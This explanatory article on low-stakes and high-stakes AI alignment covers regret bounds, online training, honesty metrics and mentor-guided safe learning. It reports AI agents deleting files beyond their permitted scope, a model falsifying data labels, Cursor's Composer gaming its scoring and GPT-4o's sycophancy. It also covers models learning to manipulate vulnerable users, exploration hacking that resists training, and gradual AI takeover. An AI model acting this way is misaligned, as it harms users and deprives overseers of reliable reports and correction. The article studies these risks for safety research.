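# Low-stakes and high-stakes AI alignment, and the value of an AI that is honest on average

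## What makes a decision low-stakes or high-stakes

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Researchers often distinguish between two kinds of setting. In a *low-stakes setting*, a small number of decisions cannot do serious, lasting harm before someone corrects the system. In a *high-stakes setting*, one or a few decisions can do serious, irreversible harm. The distinction matters because most current methods for shaping AI behaviour improve a system's average behaviour, which protects people far better when they have time to correct the occasional failures.

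A *decision* here is any single output with consequences, either an answer that someone relies on or a command that the AI executes itself. The *stakes* are the most that anyone can lose through it, which may be much more than anyone usually loses. How much counts as lost depends on whether the harm can be repaired. Harm is *recoverable* when people can notice it and repair it without too great a burden. It is *permanent* when they cannot, either because what was harmed is gone or because too much already depends on the error by the time people notice it.

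### Stakes belong to the deployment

Suppose an administrator asks an AI whether last night's backup finished, and the AI says it did when it didn't. At one company, an engineer tests the backups every week, finds the gap and runs the job again, so the false answer wastes an hour of work. At another company, the administrator was waiting for that answer before wiping the old servers, and wipes them within the hour. The same false answer has different stakes because the companies differ in what people do next and how soon anyone checks, and the AI may be unable to observe either.

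Deleting files is a routine computer operation, and whether it is a nuisance or a disaster depends mostly on whether another copy survives. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), he recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not reach them. In a case covered by Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, and months of work were lost.

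Speed matters too. Cross also describes a September incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. Hardly any supervisor could have stepped in that fast, so for the purpose of correcting the AI, the deletions were effectively one decision.

Developers can therefore lower the stakes without changing the model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that does research inside an AI company. They imagine two copies, one that advises staff but cannot run code, and another that can run any code but only in a datacentre with no outside connection. The second copy works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the operators reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues think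 it plausible that this setting is low-stakes, given secure isolation and a system that is not *extremely* superhuman. They recognise, however, that both copies can still influence the people who read their output. If staff take an irreversible step because of a false result, the stakes are high again despite the isolation.

### Averages and worst cases

*Average-case performance* is how well a system does across all the cases it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. *Worst-case performance* is how well it does on its worst case. An AI that loses its owner one dollar on each of a thousand decisions has the same average as an AI that loses a thousand dollars on one decision and nothing on the other 999. The difference hardly matters to an owner with a million dollars. An owner with five hundred dollars can stop using the first AI after ten bad decisions, but the second bankrupts her in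 a single decision, before she has seen it lose anything.

Tests usually measure average performance on the cases the testers had available. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those cases and the ones the system encounters in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. It is trained on reports with temperatures averaging 10 degrees Celsius, then starts to receive reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20. Good behaviour on the old reports is some evidence of good behaviour on the new ones, but doesn't guarantee it.

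An AI can also fail unexpectedly without a distributional shift. Training can miss a failure because it is too rare to come up, as Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A fault that occurs once in a million decisions will probably not appear in ten thousand tests, but a popular product may make a million decisions in a morning.

### Dividing the alignment problem

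In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research divided the alignment problem into low-stakes and high-stakes parts. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the idea was basically Paul Christiano's. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had formally defined the low-stakes setting in 2021. Researchers already divided the problem another way, into choosing the right training objective and making sure that the AI still pursues it in unfamiliar situations. The division by stakes is based instead on how much damage the AI can do before anyone retrains it.

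The low-stakes half of the problem is the case where no single decision can do much damage, but people have trouble telling good decisions from bad ones. Filan's example is a robot chief executive at Amazon. The company wants to reward the robot for decisions that raise profits in the long run, but it can't be sure which decisions those are. Ziegler expects this trouble to be general, because people want powerful AI precisely for the things they can't do, and often can't evaluate, themselves. Because no single decision can be disastrous, developers can watch the AI at work, keep training it on the decisions it actually makes, and tolerate some bad ones. Success then depends on whether the training rewards the right things.

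In the high-stakes half, people can tell good decisions from bad ones, but even one catastrophic decision is unacceptable. Ziegler and colleagues assume a process that can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example during training. They also assume that this process may cost too much to run all the time. A developer might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not at the hundreds of millions that follow in use. The puzzle of the robot executive does not arise here. The remaining task is to build a system that avoids the forbidden act when no one is checking, while still doing its ordinary job well. In Redwood's experiment, injuries in machine-written stories stood in for catastrophes. When Filan asked how low the risk had to be, Ziegler answered that AI must never irreversibly take control from humanity. Failures from which people can recover might be tolerable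 at some low rate.

Filan reasoned that solving both halves should solve the whole problem, because if developers train a system on the right thing and it never makes a catastrophic mistake, then everything is fine by construction. "I think that's the hope," Ziegler replied, at least as far as alignment is concerned.

Solving the low-stakes and high-stakes problems separately would leave a gap between them. A solution to the low-stakes problem would supply a judge who is right often enough for training to work, but who may be wrong about a few strange cases, since those do little harm in a low-stakes setting. Work on the high-stakes problem starts with a judge who recognises a catastrophe in any example, however strange. Someone still has to work out how to get from the first judge to the second. Ziegler did not treat the two problems as independent either. He said that an AI that behaves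 well in training and turns on its operators afterwards is mainly a high-stakes problem, but that poor oversight in training is one way to end up with such an AI. The division is probably best treated as a pair of easier problems that are worth solving, with some difficulty remaining in combining their solutions.

Low-stakes failures can still add up to serious harm, because the definition only limits what a few decisions can do, not what a million can do. For example, an AI that writes short news summaries might tilt each one very slightly towards one political party. No single summary does a reader much harm, and if someone notices the tilt, the developers can retrain the model and stop the damage. But if each summary looks fair on its own, the tilt may go uncorrected, and after two years it may have decided an election. An AI could even take over a company's affairs through thousands of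 small steps over many months, and that would still be a low-stakes failure. Partly for this reason, Buhl and colleagues have the operators reset the datacentre between runs, which limits how many actions the AI can coordinate.

### Honesty and correctness

When people cannot judge a decision themselves, they can ask the AI about it. The AI may well know whether a piece of code is sound or a summary is slanted. Honesty matters because people could oversee the decision much more easily if they could trust the answer.

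An AI is *honest* when it neither asserts what it believes is false nor deliberately creates false beliefs. It is *correct* when what it asserts is true. Friedl and colleagues define the difference precisely for questions about the value of a variable. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value, and honest if no other value seems more probable to the AI, given what it has observed. In their weather example, a station's wind gauge jams and then always shows no wind. An AI that doesn't know about the fault and reports a calm day during a gale is honest but wrong. An AI that knows about the fault and thinks a gale is more likely, but still reports calm, is dishonest even if the day turns out to be calm.

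Honesty is in one respect less demanding than correctness. No AI can always be correct, because none knows everything, but any AI could in principle always give its best guess. However, honesty is harder to grade, because it requires some access to what the AI believes rather than just an answer key, and philosophers still argue over whether "believes" is the right word.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer a model's beliefs from its answers. They ask about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also raise the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be correct more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honest less often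 (−0.60). Newer models have long since replaced these, but the correlations are still a good reason not to infer honesty from an accuracy score. The benchmark counts only outright lies, so a model that misleads by leaving things out can pass.

Some researchers define honesty more broadly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), it includes holding back when one does not know and stating a degree of confidence that matches how often one is right. By that standard, a sincerely overconfident AI does badly even though it has told no lies. A model can also score well on factuality and badly on honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 had the best factuality score (0.76) and the worst honesty score (0.14). Across all the models evaluated, the two scores were positively but only weakly correlated.

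Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI might instead learn to give whatever answer its judges would accept, and it would then behave exactly like an honest one until it met a question that the judges would get wrong. An honest AI may still be the likelier result, but the theorem suggests that developers will have to work with evidence that an AI is honest in most cases, without proof that it is honest in all.

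OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports something similar. That model follows instructions to assert what it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the falsehood to be low-harm.

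Both models seem more careful with the truth when they think more depends on it, which could be reassuring. But Apollo concluded little from the low rates it found, because it had only a short time for testing and the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. A model can also misjudge the stakes, as when the AI that reported a finished backup could not see that an administrator was waiting to wipe the servers.

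An honesty rate counts every answer equally. At 99.9%, a thousand answers in every million are dishonest, whether all of them concern restaurants or one of them is the answer about the backup. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the most important answer is honest.

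## How training on average behaviour works when mistakes are recoverable

An average such as an honesty rate is a better guide in a low-stakes setting, where developers have time to act on what they learn. They can keep training the AI on the decisions it makes in use, which researchers call *online training*. If someone scores those decisions accurately, the AI shouldn't keep making the same mistakes for long.

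### The training loop

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer only briefly, so the stakes are very low. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model behind Tab on live use.

Cursor's model decides whether to show the programmer a suggestion, and which one. The programmer accepts or ignores it, and Cursor turns that reaction into a score. In a simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's average score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor then adjusts the model to make high-scoring choices more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and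 sends the new version to users, whose reactions supply the next round of data. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Suppose a popular programming library changes overnight, and the model starts suggesting code that no longer works. Programmers reject the suggestions, and after a couple of hours those rejections reach the training data and the model begins to adapt. Nobody at Cursor has to foresee the change. Christiano described the same process in an interview with Filan (2021), saying that the system may behave badly for a while as its inputs change, but the developers eventually train it on those cases.

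This is why a distribution shift does little damage here. If each decision can lose at most $1 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, a shift that one round of retraining can fix costs at most $100. But shifts must come more slowly than retraining. If the inputs change completely every 100 decisions, the model will always be training on cases that no longer come up.

Few language models learn this way. Jackson and his co-authors say that most other providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the dominant approach. These developers can also correct mistakes, but their models make far more decisions before each correction.

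### Christiano's definition

Christiano's 2021 definition of the low-stakes setting makes the argument precise. At each step t, from 1 to T, the AI receives an input `x[t]` and produces an output `y[t]`. The utility `U[t](y)` is how well things are expected to turn out, counting all consequences, if the AI outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned AI would at every later step. ρ (rho) is an upper limit on how much one decision can change that utility. Training has a latency of k decisions, meaning that the developers can train on everything up to step t before the AI makes decision t + k.

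The goal is for total utility to fall short of what an aligned model would achieve by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). This shortfall is called the *regret*. Christiano calls the setting low-stakes because the bound is useful only if ρk, the most damage that AI can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

Whether a mistake is recoverable affects the size of ρ. `U[t](y)` is defined assuming aligned behaviour afterwards, so it already accounts for any repair that an aligned AI would make. If later decisions can correct a false report about a backup, a company loses an hour's work, but if they can't, it loses its records. If the AI then fails to make a repair it could have made, that loss counts against the later decision.

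Christiano prefers this definition to one about the AI's goals because it describes only the environment, requiring that nobody in the deployment can ruin things very fast. He told Filan that he worries about research problems that assume part of the algorithm works, because researchers can end up moving most of the difficulty into that part. A developer can check whether a deployment meets this definition without first determining the AI's goals.

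### Adding up the regret

Let `y*[t]` be the aligned model's output at step t. If an aligned AI made every decision, the result would be worth `U[t](y*[t])` at t = 1; call this V*. The actual result is worth `U[t](y[t])` at t = T, because no decisions remain after the last one; call this V. The regret is V* − V. (Christiano wrote the subtraction the other way round, which would make losses negative.)

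To get from V* to V, start with the aligned history and swap in the AI's actual decisions one at a time. Swapping in decision t changes the expected utility from `U[t](y*[t])` to `U[t](y[t])`. The next swap starts from exactly that value, because `U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])`. Both sides describe a history in which the actual AI has made every decision up to t and an aligned AI makes the rest. All the intermediate values cancel, which leaves:

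`V* − V = sum over t of ( U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )`

For example, suppose a shop lets an AI place three orders for stock. If every order were aligned, the shop would expect to make $100. The AI's first order is too large, so the shop can expect only $98 even if the later orders are aligned. The second order is as good as an aligned one, and the third loses another dollar. The shop ends up with $97, which is $3 less than the original $100 and equals the sum of the three shortfalls of $2, $0 and $1.

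Each decision is compared with what an aligned AI would do in the situation the AI has created, which may be worse than any an aligned AI would have got into. This makes training easier because developers can score each decision in the situation where the AI made it. If they can limit the sum of the shortfalls from the aligned AI's decisions, they also limit the total loss.

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the hidden constant, the bound on the AI's total loss after a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. The AI can lose at most one per decision, so this is 10% of the largest possible loss. After a hundred million decisions, the bound is a million, or 1% of the largest possible loss. As a share of that loss, the bound is k/√T, so it gives no information until T exceeds k², which here is 10,000 decisions, because until then it is at least as large as the most the AI could lose.

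### Where the square root comes from

The √T comes from online learning theory, which studies learners that have to act while they learn. Its standard result is about a learner that adjusts its settings slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Let D be the distance between the learner's initial settings and the target's, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η (eta) the learning rate, which scales the adjustments. If the loss is *convex*, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no lesser dips where the learner could get stuck, total regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

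The term D²/(2η) accounts for the regret from starting in the wrong place, and it is large when the adjustments are small. The term ηG²T/2 accounts for the regret from overreacting to individual decisions, which grows with the size of the adjustments. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is DG√T. The average regret per decision therefore shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate.

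Delay makes this worse, though by less than Christiano's formula allows. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the best achievable regret for convex losses as O(√(τT)), where τ (tau) is a constant delay. If k is used for τ, a million decisions with k = 100 give a regret of 10,000 instead of the 100,000 from Christiano's formula, or 1% of the largest possible loss instead of 10%.

The two bounds give very different results for a real product. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours means a latency k of about 25 to 33 million decisions. Under Christiano's bound of k√T, where T is the total number of decisions, Cursor would have to run Tab for more than four thousand years before the bound fell below the largest possible loss. Under √(kT), the bound is about 1.3 to 1.5% of that loss after one year. This share equals √(k/T), so it depends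 only on the length of a training cycle relative to the time in use, not on how many requests Tab handles per day. These figures omit the constants, which could be large for a model with billions of parameters.

Users usually react only to the suggestion they saw, so nobody learns how they would have reacted to another one. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) proves a regret bound for learners that see only the score of the option they chose. The bound has an additional term of T^(3/4)√n, where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions. With a billion dimensions and a hundred million decisions, that term alone is about three hundred times the largest possible total loss, so developers can't use the theorem to find a large model's regret. Language models may do better than the bound suggests,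 because their developers can calculate how each parameter affected the chance of the chosen output and so learn more from each score.

### Can training find the aligned model?

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the √T bound doesn't apply to it, and training may never find the best solution. Christiano acknowledged this in 2021 and gave a heuristic reply. He argued that this limitation handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so models should be compared with the best one that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thought that this explanation would supply most of what the bound needs. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this picture, and he was prepared to change his mind if others were not.

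The reply is reasonable, but it lowers the standard. The best model that training can find may still be worse than the people who did the job before. A company deciding whether to replace its accountants with an AI would want to compare the two.

There is also some theoretical reason to doubt that training leads to the model with the least regret. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can favour a simpler solution over one with lower regret. In the underlying theory, the advantage of lower regret grows in proportion to the amount of experience, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. Training should therefore favour the lower-regret solution eventually, but this could take a long time if an aligned model has to be more complicated than a nearly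 aligned one. The delay may be acceptable in a low-stakes setting, because a model that loses a thousandth of ρ on every decision adds only 0.1 percentage points to the share lost.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for online reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which of a model's answers they prefer and training favours that kind of answer. Under its conditions, which include bounded rewards, total regret never exceeds a fixed number, however long training continues. The main step in the proof is to show that every candidate the learner could settle on is either as good as the best one or worse by at least some minimum amount. Feedback can therefore rule out the inferior candidates for good, and the chance of choosing one falls so quickly that the losses have a finite sum.

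If real deployments met those conditions, Christiano's √T would be far too pessimistic. However, the proof assumes that people's true preferences are among the possibilities the learner considers and that their feedback faithfully reflects those preferences.

Repeated retraining seems to work, at least for a few rounds. Dong and colleagues had small language models play two text-based puzzle games without being told the rules. After each batch of games, each model wrote down what it had learned, and the researchers trained it to play as well without the notes as it did with them. The models won more often with each round and kept their ability to follow unrelated instructions.

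*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a similar result with real conversations. Training on what users wrote after the model answered improved alignment and instruction-following on standard tests without harming other abilities. Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, on live use and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. None of these experiments measured regret against an aligned model, since nobody has one to compare with. But they do show that a neural network can keep improving as it trains on its own stream of decisions, the part of Christiano's reply that seemed most doubtful.

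### Accurate scores

Christiano starts from a perfect score, one that equals `U[t](y)` exactly. No one can compute this score, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He therefore asks only that the AI do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

Buhl and colleagues add a term for an imperfect score, which makes the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). Here ε′ is the share of decisions that the AI still gets wrong once it has learned all it can from the score. With ε′ = 1% and the earlier numbers, the total is 11% of the largest possible loss after a million decisions and 2% after a hundred million. More training cannot bring it below 1%, because the remaining mistakes come from flaws in the score.

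Buhl and colleagues expect random scoring errors to cancel out over many decisions, so they worry about systematic errors. They hope to reduce these by having AIs debate each answer in front of a judge. Systematic errors are common when the judges are ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart-shaped "Love" reactions. In a live test, the version with the strongest training received 28% more of them but scored worse on helpfulness and safety than a version without this training. When the researchers trained too strongly for Love reactions, the model began adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to the end of its replies.

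Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its scoring. Cursor had been throwing out examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't.

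That seems right for code, which people can run, but less convincing where users like the faulty behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

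OpenAI could undo the update in days, so the mistake in the model was recoverable. But more training on the same ratings would probably have made it worse. The correction depended on people who looked at something other than the score, and it came too late for any user who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

Inaccurate scores can do harm even when nearly all the judges are reliable. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, so a developer monitoring average behaviour would have seen very little wrong.

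Waiting for more evidence can make a score more accurate, but it also delays the AI's learning. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that writes his emails. He could judge each email as it goes out, wait for his friend's reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the emails had helped to build a lasting friendship. Later judgements are easier in that they draw on more facts, but they give the AI more time to influence what he judges by. If he waits three years, the AI will also have sent three years of emails before it learns anything from the first. In terms of the regret bound, waiting lowers ε′ and raises k.

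Online training also doesn't entirely remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because even though the model can train on new cases, the judge has to score them correctly from the start.

### Exploration and tampering

Training by reward can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. Developers usually have the model act with some randomness so that better options come up, and Christiano's definition assumes this too. But a model that could recognise training might avoid an option to keep training from reinforcing it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately built models that resisted training in this way, and found that monitoring could catch simple forms of it. If the withheld behaviour would have been better by some fixed amount each time, the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with a bad score. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a model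 is not giving up substantial reward by holding back, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably.

The AI must also be unable to corrupt the training process. If it could alter its own scores or switch off the retraining, correction might never come, and k could grow without limit. Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting rules this out by requiring that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt training or seize resources from people. A developer still has to ensure that this condition holds, and Buhl and colleagues note that this may require separate evidence that an AI agent won't disable its own online training.

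This condition covers all AI systems together because many of them act at once. A thousand copies of a model make a thousand times as many decisions between updates as a single copy would, so the total damage ρk may be significant even if each copy's share is trivial.

### Losing control in small steps

Small losses can still add up, as with the slanted news summaries, and Christiano does not consider the low-stakes setting safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change to infrastructure or government has to be made in tiny steps over thousands of days. No AI could take over suddenly there. But if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing, they might approve one harmful step after another, and their situation would still get worse.

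The regret bound gives no protection here because it is defined on true losses, while training uses only the judge's estimate of them. The AI may keep getting good scores from the judge.

In the interview, Christiano uses a bill to fund infrastructure as an example of a decision that people would struggle to judge. An AI could easily draft two versions, but even a thousand people reading both might not know which was better for the country. If the AI consistently favoured the version that left slightly more to AI systems and slightly less to people, each bill might still look sensible.

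People could also find it difficult to stop relying on AI once they became uneasy. Christiano expects AI to do most intellectual work eventually, so without it they might have no comparably efficient way to get things done. They might also be unsure whether anything was wrong. His default picture of failure is a slow drift in which people understand less and less of what is going on. He compares them to someone who is very rich on paper and keeps giving instructions that never lead to anything, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible.

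By then the setting may no longer be low-stakes. Christiano warns that the AI systems may have taken over the means by which people could have given the work to someone else. If those means include the ability to retrain the AI, then a long series of decisions, each harmless because people could still retrain it, will have removed that ability.

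## Why that guarantee fails when one mistake is permanent

The regret bound for low-stakes settings is useless when a single decision can lose everything. Suppose a company's records are worth $1 million, and an AI that manages its servers can delete them all, backups included, with one command. Then ρ, the most that one decision can lose, is $1 million. If we ignore the hidden constant, the bound of ρk√T is at least $1 million from the first decision onwards. No AI could lose more than that, so the bound holds even for an AI that deletes the records on its first day.

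Retraining the AI on its mistake may stop it from ever deleting anything again, but it can't recover the records. The AI's later decisions will even look faultless by Christiano's measure, because an aligned AI in the same situation couldn't recover them either.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves a related result about controllers, which are programs that keep a quantity such as a temperature near its target. A controller that doesn't know exactly how the system will respond can have regret that grows as slowly as anyone likes while its largest deviation from the target has no limit. The controller with the best worst case has regret that grows in proportion to time when every deviation is penalized, so an engineer who judged designs by that regret would reject the safest one.

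### From a sum to a product

Adding up payoffs makes sense only if a good round can make up for a bad one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the payoffs instead. They use *catastrophe* for any irreparable error, including a car crash or a serious medical mistake. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all the rounds without one. The rounds need not be independent, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier rounds.

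Suppose an agent has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 100,000 rounds. Its expected payoffs add up to 99,990 out of a possible 100,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per round would have to fall to about one in ten million.

Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average per round goes to zero, and *subconstant* if the total goes to zero. The table shows what this means for an agent that faces the same risk in every round.

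| Risk of catastrophe in each round | Overall risk when T = 10,000 | Overall risk when T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% |
| 1/(T√T) | 1% | 0.1% |

The risk per round goes to zero in every row as T grows. But over T rounds, a risk of 1/√T per round adds up to √T, the rate at which the low-stakes bound grows, so catastrophe becomes almost certain. The total also goes to zero only in the bottom row.

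Minimising the sum of the risks in each round can still be safe, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never greater than that sum. The sum itself has to go to zero, not just the average risk per round. Plaut and colleagues prove the same subconstant bound for sums as for products.

The total can be smaller over a longer run because the agent knows in advance how long it will operate, and it is more careful from the start if it expects to run for longer. Within a single run, the total doesn't shrink, and every round can add to it.

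### Why trial and error is not enough

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying everything, which is dangerous when an action can't be undone, such as a command that destroys records. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two unmarked actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). An agent with no other information can only guess, and because the result is permanent, it can't use what it learns.

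*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. Therefore, unless the environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, every possible event must either happen or become permanently out of reach. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent either destroys itself or loses so much of its power to act that it no longer can.

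An agent stuck in a trap can still count as optimal under the standard definition, because no policy could do better from there. The AI that deleted the company's records looked faultless afterwards for the same reason. To address this, Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands control to the mentor less and less often.

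### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent also has a mentor. For example, the agent could be an AI that decides which patients in a hospital should receive a drug, and the mentor could be a doctor. In each round, the AI sees a patient's record (the input) and either chooses an action or asks the doctor. If it asks, the doctor shows it what she would do, and it does that. The doctor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one.

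The agent never observes its payoffs. If a patient survives, nobody learns whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent can learn only from the doctor's answers. Its regret, which is the doctor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, must go to zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which it asks the doctor must also go to zero, so that it eventually needs little supervision.

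To learn anything about patients it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some connection between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If x is the current input, x′ is an earlier one, π is the mentor's policy and μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y on input x, then:

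`|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)`

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what she would do for x′. L is a constant that limits how fast this difference can grow as the cases become less alike. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying the earlier decision adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs to measure how far a new case is from those it has asked about.

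### An agent that rarely asks

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear, there are environments in which the agent's regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In those environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, which the mentor is certain to avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

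For example, suppose L is 1, the agent asks only 1,000 questions in a million rounds, and the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is just as safe at the section's edges but riskier towards the middle, where the chance of catastrophe peaks at 1 in 20,000. Because the two actions are equally safe at the edges, the safer one can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from the mentor's answer in one.

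The agent must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them, or about 450,000 rounds. Each of those rounds carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections has to be in the right range. With only 1,000, the agent could ask once in each and learn every answer. With a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it were wrong every time. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then over a long enough period there is always a number of sections between these extremes.

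This is a worst-case result, so a hospital need not be like this. But a mentor, or anything similar, can't guarantee safety without some further assumption.

### When occasional questions are enough

The worst case depends on a mentor whose behaviour follows no pattern from one section to the next. The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies simple enough to learn. Learning theorists have two standard measures of how complex such a class is.

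The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Suppose the doctor treats everyone whose temperature is above some cut-off, but the AI doesn't know where the cut-off is. For any one patient, some cut-offs lead to treatment and others don't, but no cut-off treats the cooler of two patients and leaves out the hotter one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T does.

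The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary chooses each input after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, and the learner sees the right answer after each guess. This number is infinite for the temperature rule, because the adversary can always pick a temperature between the highest one known to be below the cut-off and the lowest one known to be above it, and then declare the learner's guess wrong.

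Such an adversary has to choose inputs from an ever narrower gap. It can't do this if the inputs are *smooth*, because it then chooses only a probability distribution, and no set of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. With σ = 0.1, a range that contains 1% of possible temperatures can come up at most 10% of the time.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can meet both of its goals if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Ordinary online learning works under the same conditions, so allowing for catastrophe additionally requires only a mentor and local generalisation.

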